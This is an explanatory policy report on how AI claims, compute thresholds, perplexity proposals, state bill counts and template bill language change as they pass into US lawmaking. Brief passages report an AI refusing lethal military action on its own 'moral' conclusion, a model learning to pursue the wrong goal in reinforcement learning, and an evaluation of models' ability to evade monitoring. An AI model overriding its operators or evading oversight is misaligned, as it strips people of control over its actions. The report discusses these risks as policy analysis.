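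Marcus's correction on another subject affected the questioning for only about a minute. Senator Josh Hawley said that a group of technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed the letter, told him that this was not quite right, because the letter covered only systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and supported other research. Hawley used the narrower version in his next question to Marcus, but then asked Altman whether he would pause "any further development". Blumenthal went on to warn against a "flat stop sign", which the letter had not proposed.

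Numbers can also lose their qualifiers. In July Amodei described a study of whether AI could help people misuse biology. It found that existing tools could fill in some steps in making a weapon, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He said that extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in the rest. Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, had already said that "a number of you" put the timeline at two years before "we see" some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. He had left out the upper end of the range and described a risk as something that would happen. Amodei was the only one of the three witnesses to give that forecast in his spoken statement.

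Here, unlike in the cancer example, the senator was exaggerating a danger. A study that looked only for inflated benefits would miss it.

Other people in the room made most of the corrections. Marcus corrected two claims, one of them about a rival's views, and Hirono's scepticism brought out the limit on licensing. Marcus also volunteered to Hawley that a paper he was citing on chatbots and political opinions had not yet been peer reviewed. These corrections suggest that a panel whose members disagree will preserve qualifiers better than a panel of allies. The four executives who testified in May 2025 had less reason to correct one another.

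### What 16,130 transcripts can add

A handful of exchanges can't show what is normal. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, built a much larger collection from the transcripts of 16,130 hearings between 2003 and early 2022. They divided the transcripts into 3.3 million stretches of speech and trained a language model to separate questions from answers. The model was right on 87 percent of a sample of 800 hand-labelled examples.

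They then tested whether a model could predict the questioner's party from the question alone, with the speakers' names removed. It was right 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent for always guessing the party that asked more questions. In House Energy and Commerce, the model scored 64 percent against a baseline of 55, while in Senate Commerce, which heard Altman in 2025, it did almost no better than the baseline.

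Members of different parties phrase their questions slightly differently. If some members ask questions to make a party's point, they have little reason to repeat a witness's caveats, which would weaken the point. This is an inference, because Rudra and colleagues did not compare what witnesses said with how members restated it.

They counted hedge words and found that Republicans used more of them, along with more assertive words. The AI hearings show why such counts wouldn't work as a measure of caution. Blumenthal hedged his remark on biological dangers by saying the timeline "may be shorter", but the remark was less cautious than Amodei's version. Graham's summary of IBM's position left out nearly everything Montgomery had said without adding or removing any hedge words.

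### Meetings without a transcript

The best-known AI meetings of 2023 have no public transcript. Between September and December, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators, closed to the press and the public. The guests at the first forum included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Schumer also invited union leaders such as Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the civil rights advocate Maya Wiley, and Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who criticised the Horizon fellowships a month later.

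Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. Musk and Shuler probably had very different roles in mind, but a show of hands can't record such differences, so the public learned only that they agreed. Schumer's office published written statements from the guests, so readers can see what the guests planned to tell the senators but not what the senators asked or misunderstood.

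Congress still uses informal formats. Representative Min's office posted an article about a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, apparently held in 2026, where members met with AI executives and academics. Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried there that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because a model had reached a "moral" conclusion. A formal hearing record would show whether anyone in the room told him how likely that was, but a roundtable need not produce a record.

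Even a full hearing transcript doesn't capture everything lawmakers learn about AI. Blumenthal mentioned that classified briefings on the subject "have abounded". Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious in person in a way that television didn't convey. The official record also comes out two months to two years late, according to Rudra and colleagues, and by then a committee may have finished with the bill.

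### What a proper measurement would need

To measure how often hearings strip technical claims of their qualifiers, a researcher would have to start from the claims rather than from the members. For each claim, the researcher would record the original finding and its qualifiers, then find every later restatement by a member, including the accurate ones, which are needed to calculate a rate. The sample would have to include claims about both dangers and benefits.

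A study of technical claims in hearings would also have to include the written material. The Government Publishing Office's plain-text version of the May 2023 hearing omits the prepared statements and written answers, which the full volume reproduces as images. A researcher using only the plain text would record a qualifier as missing even if the witness had put it in writing. The study would also need each member's earlier remarks on the subject, because Blumenthal was talking about cancer before Altman testified.

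At least two people should judge each restatement without knowing the speaker's party or employer, and their rate of agreement should be corrected for chance. Suppose two coders judge 200 restatements and agree on 170, or 85 percent. If each decides that 70 percent of the restatements lost a qualifier, they would agree on 58 percent by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, here (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. Most researchers would accept that for a judgement this subjective, though they might want the coders to discuss the cases where they differed.

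The hardest part would be finding something to compare hearings with. If a senator leaves out a qualifier in a hearing, it may already have been missing from his staff memo. If a few offices shared their briefing memos in confidence, a researcher could see whether qualifiers were lost before the hearing or during it. Language models could do much of the first sorting, as one did with citations for Tran and colleagues, but the researcher would still need access to the memos.

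## How two numbers travelled: the compute threshold and the count of state AI bills

Two numbers have shaped the American argument over AI law since 2023. One is 10^26 computing operations, the threshold at which several laws begin to treat an AI model as a possible source of catastrophe. The other is "over 1,000", the count of state AI bills that supporters cite when they ask Congress to preempt state law. Both began as working figures with conditions attached. Numbers are easier to trace than remarks because people tend to copy them exactly, even when they omit the conditions.

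### What 10^26 counts

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Every adjustment takes additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. The threshold of 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, applies to that total.

An outsider usually estimates the figure from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training run. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of their top speed:

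20,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^24 a day

The company would pass 10^25 in about a week and 10^26 in 72 days. At 30 percent of top speed, it would need 96 days to reach 10^26. An outsider who knew that the run had lasted 85 days, but not how fast the chips had run, couldn't say whether the model had passed 10^26.

The developer can make a better estimate from the model's design. For an ordinary language model, the total is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and the company would know this before buying any chips.

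Outside estimates of the computation used to train real models rely heavily on guesswork. One calculation on the LessWrong page *my picture of the present in ai* assumes that 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips run for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed, using 8-bit numbers. This gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and the page suggests about 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos model. The chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a wrong assumption about the format would make the estimate wrong by about a factor of two.

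### The argument over a crude number

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for the threshold in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They called training compute the most suitable metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with what a model can do, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They proposed the threshold as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. Crossing it would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would help decide which safeguards a model needs. They also recommended that regulators update the threshold and add other measures over time.

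The practical argument for a compute threshold is strongest when compared with the alternatives. In the invented case of Model K, the legal definition relied on a hacking test whose result depended on hints from the tester. Nobody can run such a test until the model exists, and a company can dispute the result. Users can only be counted later still. With a compute threshold, a company knows when it plans a training run whether the law will apply, and a university lab or small start-up can tell without hiring a lawyer that it is exempt.

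Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, in effect replied with *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also from 2024. She concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama-3 8B outperformed a year later. By the six-times rule, training Llama took about a fifth as much compute as training Falcon. Developers can also improve a finished model by having it reason at length or use tools when it answers, and training totals leave out the compute this uses. Hooker preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and that combine several measures.

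The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Heim and Koessler accept that the compute threshold is a rough proxy. They disagree mostly about how legislatures will use it. Heim and Koessler's version is reasonable if lawmakers treat the threshold as a first screen and keep revising it, but Hooker is right if they set it once and leave it.

Later work made revising the threshold look more urgent. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when that figure entered American policy, would take 10^25 by early 2026. Their range for the halving time, five to fourteen months, would put the date anywhere from early 2025 to late 2027.

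Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that the laws then on the way assumed companies would improve their models through ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were turning instead to reasoning at the time of use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a related shift to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A training threshold can cover the compute used for reinforcement learning if the law is drafted to include it, but it can't cover the compute used to answer users' questions, because that isn't training.

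### From an executive order into state law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. Bordelon later reported for Politico that the RAND Corporation had helped shape the order's reporting rules. The order made the threshold interim, to apply until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions, and required the department to keep those conditions up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished a permanent rule, but by then state bills already included the threshold.

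| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Allowance for the number's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | A report to the federal government | Interim figure; a line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | A state agency could change the figure from 2027 |
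| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; yearly review from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, incident reports | Also covers some smaller models trained on a covered model's output |
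| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | Presumption of "systemic risk", with testing and reporting duties | The company can contest it; the European Commission can move the line or add models below it |

In early 2024, state senator Scott Wiener used the number in California's SB 1047, whose sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. To account for efficiency gains, his first version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Critics fairly objected that a developer couldn't know in advance whether its model would qualify, and amendments replaced the clause with the $100 million cost test. This made the bill more predictable but worse at keeping up with the technology. Under the bill, crossing the threshold brought safety duties as well as the kind of reporting the executive order required. Wiener could argue that most of those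 duties were to assess and plan, which is close to what Heim and Koessler had in mind.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones "could give the public a false sense of security". This is close to Hooker's objection. Researchers had cited the weakness of the proxy as a reason to revise the threshold or combine it with other tests, but Newsom cited it as a reason to veto the bill. The industry had lobbied hard against the bill for its own reasons, so the technical argument may not have decided the veto.

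Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and handles post-training compute better than its predecessor. New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, dealt with a different loophole, distillation, in which a developer trains a small model cheaply on the output of a large one. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that moved it closer to California's law. The EU's text probably does the best job of these of keeping the compute threshold as a first screen, because a company can argue that its model doesn't belong on the list. Its threshold is also ten times lower.

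The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, would take over regulation in this area. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the large developers it covers are those with more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. They would have to publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for judging whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The draft defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A revenue test is as easy to check as a compute test, but it identifies companies with high revenue rather than powerful models, so it would miss a small firm that trained a very dangerous model on borrowed money.

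### Moving the line to 10^25

Anthropic is one of the companies these laws cover. In December 2026 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to a Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders assume, and a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models.

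Even Anthropic may not have expected this. In early 2025 it told the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if any one of its models crossed the threshold, but the reports that the law requires for each new frontier model wouldn't apply to models below the threshold.

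McCandlish said that Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks it trains more efficiently, though he conceded that he can't see their data. A rival might reply that Anthropic can also afford the paperwork better than most.

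David Sacks, who had accused AI safety donors of manufacturing public distrust, had already made that reply. In October 2026 CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported on draft legislation that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These figures are almost the same as those in the House draft. Sacks objected to the compute line on X, writing that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His argument depends on the word "eventually", because compute gets cheaper and a line that only a few companies cross in 2026 may be one that start-ups routinely cross a few years later.

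24/7 Wall St. picked up his post but lost that step. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) first reports the prediction correctly, but a paragraph later it describes a draft broad enough to pull in start-ups "far below that scale", which a law limited to models above the 10^25 threshold can't do. A congressional aide who skimmed the second description would have attributed to Sacks an objection he hadn't made.

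McCandlish's disclosure was reworded in a similar way within a day. A LessWrong user, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), restated it as saying that Anthropic's frontier models mostly use no more than 10^26 operations, and worried that agreements to monitor large computing clusters would therefore fail. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had spoken of most of the models it *released*, so the largest ones could have used more. The restatement did keep the condition that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

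### Perplexity, a proposed replacement

While Congress was considering revenue and compute, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, linked the timing to Anthropic's recent announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled.

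Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over a large sample of text, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

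In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) put OpenAI's perplexity scores at roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and under 0.8 for the company's most recent models. Perplexity can't go below 1, so these must be losses. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and under 2.2. The slip is harmless in a news story, but a statutory limit written as "a perplexity of 0.8" would never apply to any model.

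On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that a developer show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

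Perplexity avoids the efficiency problem that Hooker raised. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, its compute total falls but its loss stays the same. A METR employee made this argument in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the data but noted that the score covers only pretraining. He also noted that it changes with the training data and with the way a developer splits text into tokens, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together although nearly three years separate them. Improvement picked up again with GPT-5.3.

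Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The clearest is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), his evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

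| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted that the capability scores came from different test set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain that way.

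According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, Kaplan also argued that under a limit, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. He expected companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning too, where he sees a greater risk that a model learns to pursue the wrong thing. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would add measures of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

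Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence, from models that anyone can download, of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the result carried over to the leading closed models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over, particularly if every company moved towards methods the cap didn't restrict.

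Some retellings made the two companies look further apart than they were. Faisal's headline said that Anthropic thought the speed limit "won't work", and the article presented Kaplan's proposal as a replacement for a single cap on loss. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan's reply kept that condition. Kaplan also wrote that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks. Altman, Kaplan and Pachocki all want more than one measure, and the argument is over how much weight to give perplexity.

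Perplexity would also be harder than compute to write into law. A company can calculate its compute before a training run, and an inspector can check the figure against the chips and electricity used. Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, and each laboratory uses its own. A regulator would need a common test set and would have to keep it secret, since a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly good score. Pachocki's idea is for voluntary agreement among a few developers with similar expertise, and it may work better there than in a bill.

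### How many state AI bills there are

Supporters of preemption needed a different kind of number, one that showed the burden of state law. The phrase "over 1,000 bills" came from legislative trackers, which list anything that touches on AI. The size of the figure depends mainly on what the person counting leaves out.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, found 1,804 AI-related bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 240 were in Congress and 1,564 in the states, with the most in New York, Massachusetts and California. The total is lower than a plain keyword count would give. The researchers searched for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition", then removed bills that mention them only in passing, such as an Arizona pornography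 bill that refers to facial recognition once. They also left out about 89 budget bills.

Roughly 30 percent of the 1,804 bills focused on setting up task forces, which study a subject and usually place no requirements on the private sector. Many others dealt with AI in a single sector such as healthcare. Some bills also borrow heavily from shared templates, so the total overstates the number of separate ideas about regulation.

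The Future of Privacy Forum counted bills that could affect private companies that build or use AI, and found 210 in 42 states for 2025 (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025, *The State of State AI*). The count excludes changes to criminal law and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. Gluck, Do and Rice say they also excluded task forces, but their chart puts 7.5 percent of the bills in a task-force category, so even this narrow count may be slightly too broad.

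| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,804 | January 2023 to mid-April 2025 | State and federal bills substantially about AI or automated decisions |
| 1,564 | The same | The state bills among them |
| Over 1,000 | 2025 | Other trackers' totals for AI-related state bills |
| 210 | 2025 | State bills that could affect private AI development or use, directly or indirectly |
| About 19 | 2025 | The 9 percent of those 210 that became law |
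| 11 | 2025, by October | Signed laws that directly affect the private sector, with 9 more bills awaiting a governor's decision |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The Forum's introduction describes most of the enacted bills as concerned with government use of AI or state investment, but eleven laws on private companies would be a majority of the roughly nineteen signed. On either figure, the number of new state laws that a company had to obey in 2025 was around one percent of the number in the slogan.

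In the narrow count, Democrats introduced more than three quarters of the 210 bills, but Republicans sponsored nearly 41 percent of those that became law. Broad proposals fared worst. Of the two dozen bills on high-risk or automated decision systems, 19 never got past introduction. Connecticut's SB 2 started as a broad framework, passed the state Senate as a much narrower transparency bill, and then failed to become law. A list of introduced bills therefore gives the most weight to those that legislatures were already rejecting.

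### Who repeated the large figure

In May 2025, Lawfare published *1,000 AI Bills*, in which legal scholar Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to take preemption seriously. Within days, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the Great American AI Act, defended it in committee by pointing to more than 1,000 AI bills pending in the states. This sequence doesn't show that the article influenced the moratorium or Obernolte's argument, since everyone involved could have got the figure from the same trackers. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

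The figure reappeared that December, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The White House fact sheet described over 1,000 state bills as a threat to America's innovative culture, but the trackers showed only that the bills concerned AI. A bill to set up a study group in Vermont does not threaten innovation, and even the trade association CCIA welcomed bills of that kind without reservation. Sacks, speaking at the signing, also used the large number, but he added that over 100 of the bills had passed. That figure supports his argument much better, though it too includes laws that bind only state agencies.

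In the next attempt, the Great American AI Act, the drafters had to be specific. The bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave alone laws on their use. Roll Call reported that an explanatory document from Representative Trahan's office named five state laws the bill would override in whole or in part: a California law on disclosing training data, another on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The list may not be complete, and critics said the clause would reach further than its drafters acknowledged.

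Someone who favours preemption can accept all of this and still have a good argument. A company that offers one model to the whole country can't easily train a separate version for each state, so it follows the strictest rule everywhere. Pham and colleagues mention the "California effect", the tendency of California's rules to spread beyond its borders. A single badly drafted California law could cost developers more than 500 laws that set up task forces. Companies also have to pay people to track and oppose bills that fail, and a start-up has fewer such people than Microsoft does. On this view, "over 1,000" is a poor measure of a real problem.

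But this argument depends on the contents of a few laws, so whoever makes it has to defend overriding each one, for example by showing that California's requirement to publish a safety framework isn't worth the burden, or that Congress would do it better. Citing the number of bills lets them skip that step. A count of existing bills or laws also leaves out those that states would write in the future. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the 2026 draft because it would stop states from responding to harms that hadn't emerged yet.

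## Who writes the words of AI bills

Outside groups supply some of the wording in AI bills. Since 2024, journalists and researchers have traced several passages from a company or campaign group into a legislature. Adding or dropping a single word when copying a sentence can change which companies it covers. It is harder to find out whether the lawmaker who introduced a passage knew what it did.

### Counting the copies

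Pham and colleagues, the team from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), made the best measurement so far by comparing the 1,804 state and federal bills in their collection with three model bills. Workday, which sells human resources software, reportedly wrote one. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released another in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of businesses and mostly conservative state legislators, finalised the third in August 2024.

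Their program split each document into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and compared the rest in pairs. A pair's score depended on how many characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80 percent or more against it.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills appeared |
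|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The 25 matches are 1.4 percent of the collection. Many of the other bills only set up task forces, so a fairer comparison is with the 319 bills that Pham and colleagues grouped under consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. Even if all 25 belonged to that group, they would make up less than 8 percent of it. But the study covered only three templates, and nobody knows how many others are in circulation.

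The ACLU has a stake in the subject because it endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 Senate bill that follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence. Still, its method of comparing bills with templates is mechanical, and the ACLU found more bills resembling the civil rights template than resembling Workday's.

Matches with Workday's text fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. In March 2024, the news site The Record published the template, which Workday had marked confidential, in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Pham and colleagues think that the coverage and the campaign against the template may explain part of the fall. The shorter period covered in 2025 doesn't explain it, because the same months produced five matches with the Lawyers' Committee's text. The fall could be due to chance, since if six bills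 were each equally likely to appear in either year, one or none would appear in the later year about 11 percent of the time. Sponsors could also have kept Workday's ideas but changed the words once the template was public, which the program would have recorded as a decline.

### What ten matching sentences can miss

The method can miss borrowed language. It didn't flag Connecticut's SB 2, although The Record found that key language in the bill matched Workday's model bill nearly word for word. The sponsor, state senator James Maroney, told The Record that Workday executives had sent him the model bill and that he considered its ideas. A bill can borrow one decisive clause and still have far fewer than ten matching sentences. Pham and colleagues also used only the latest version of each bill, so an amendment could have removed matching text. For bills longer than 5,000 words, they kept only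 the passages around AI keywords, on average 23 percent of the text.

The score measures similarity in spelling, not meaning. An invented bill might say, "A deployer shall notify a person when an automated tool is the controlling factor in a decision." Changing "the controlling factor" to "a controlling factor" deletes three characters and inserts one, out of 190 in the two versions together, so the score would be roughly 1 − 4/190, or 98 percent. But the new sentence would also cover a tool that shares the decision with an interviewer. A full paraphrase could keep the rule exactly and score below 80 percent.

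The count also misses deletions. Pham and colleagues compared the AI Civil Rights Act with its template sentence by sentence and found that the bill lacked the template's section on data security. Someone had decided to leave that section out, but the bill still counted as a match.

A match also doesn't show who copied whom. Four bills from 2023 resemble the Lawyers' Committee's template, but the group didn't release it until that December. Most or all of those bills probably came first, and the bills and the template may both draw on an older text. ALEC's two matches from 2024 raise the same doubt, because many legislatures finish their sessions before August. Pham and colleagues say that the 2023 bills might have influenced Workday's template, or that legislators might have seen the template privately.

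Text can also spread without direct lobbying. Workday said that it did not lobby on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, which produced four of the nine matches with its template. Legislators in different states talk to each other. Maroney convened a working group of lawmakers from many states, which heard a presentation from a Workday executive in March 2024. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative who worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill, had also spoken to the California legislator sponsoring a similar one.

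### One clause about hiring software

The most important phrase in the Workday template limits the rules to automated tools developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". The Record found this phrase, with slight variations, in bills in at least six states.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and hires five people. The ranking alone eliminated the 480 applicants whose applications the recruiter didn't read. But the vendor sold the tool as an aid to recruiters, and the employer can truthfully say that a person made every hire, so under the clause the law might not apply.

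Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, added that an employer that claimed the exemption would not have to tell workers it was using the tool. Instead of independent audits, the template calls for impact assessments, which the company can do itself, so an outsider would have trouble contesting a claim to the exemption.

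A Workday spokesperson defended the distinction, saying the law should treat a decision that AI controls differently from one in which "an informed human is in the loop" and accountable for the result. The principle is reasonable, and a law without it might burden a company that uses software only to sort applications by date. But the clause depends partly on how the vendor marketed the tool, which is weak evidence of how a busy recruiter uses it.

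A copied clause can be judged by whether the bill's sponsor can say what it exempts. If the sponsor can name the excluded products or events and defend excluding them, the legislature has made a choice, even if a company wrote every word. If the sponsor can't, the copied text is a distortion, because someone outside the legislature has decided what the law covers. This is another example of March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, except that lawmakers receive a clause instead of a conclusion. The test doesn't identify sponsors who understand an exemption and hide the reason for it, which is a problem of honesty or influence rather than knowledge.

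Shavers would pass part of it. He told The Record that states should avoid conflicting rules that companies would struggle to follow, which is a reason to borrow text in general but doesn't explain this clause.

### Chatbots inside other services

Chatbots were the most common subject of state AI bills in 2026. Gluck and Fryc (2026), of the Future of Privacy Forum, were tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three in Congress. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with an Oregon measure that had passed earlier that month. All six had much the same structure as Oregon's, but they also contained provisions that Oregon's lacked. They would typically make a chatbot remind users that it isn't human, stop it from encouraging suicide, and add protections for children.

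Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. This makes sense for a help window on a shoe retailer's website, which doesn't need to warn customers every few hours that it isn't a person. But the exemption depends on where the chatbot sits rather than what it does, and Transformer reported that it could exempt companies such as Meta and Google. Meta offers its assistant inside Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google puts Gemini inside Search and Gmail, so a child could have the same conversation there as in a stand-alone app, without the protections. A start-up whose only product is a chatbot would still have to comply.

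The six bills also narrowed who could sue. The most restrictive left enforcement to the state attorney general alone, and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, warned that many of those offices lack the staff. The bills differed on when a company must treat a user as a child. Hawaii's would require "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", while Arizona's extra rules for children would apply only to "an account holder who is a minor". Those rules would not apply when a 13-year-old uses a free chatbot without registering, because the child has no account.

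Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied that a company can't verify a user's age without invading privacy. He said Hawaii's standard is too strict because it could push companies to check everyone's age.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on March 18. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or who had written them. Transformer took the similar wording as a sign of some coordination. Bagchi said that he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. That consistency, or legislators copying each other, could produce similar bills without a template. The sponsors' silence doesn't prove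 they couldn't explain the exemption, but a colleague could find out by asking them whether it covers the assistant inside Instagram.

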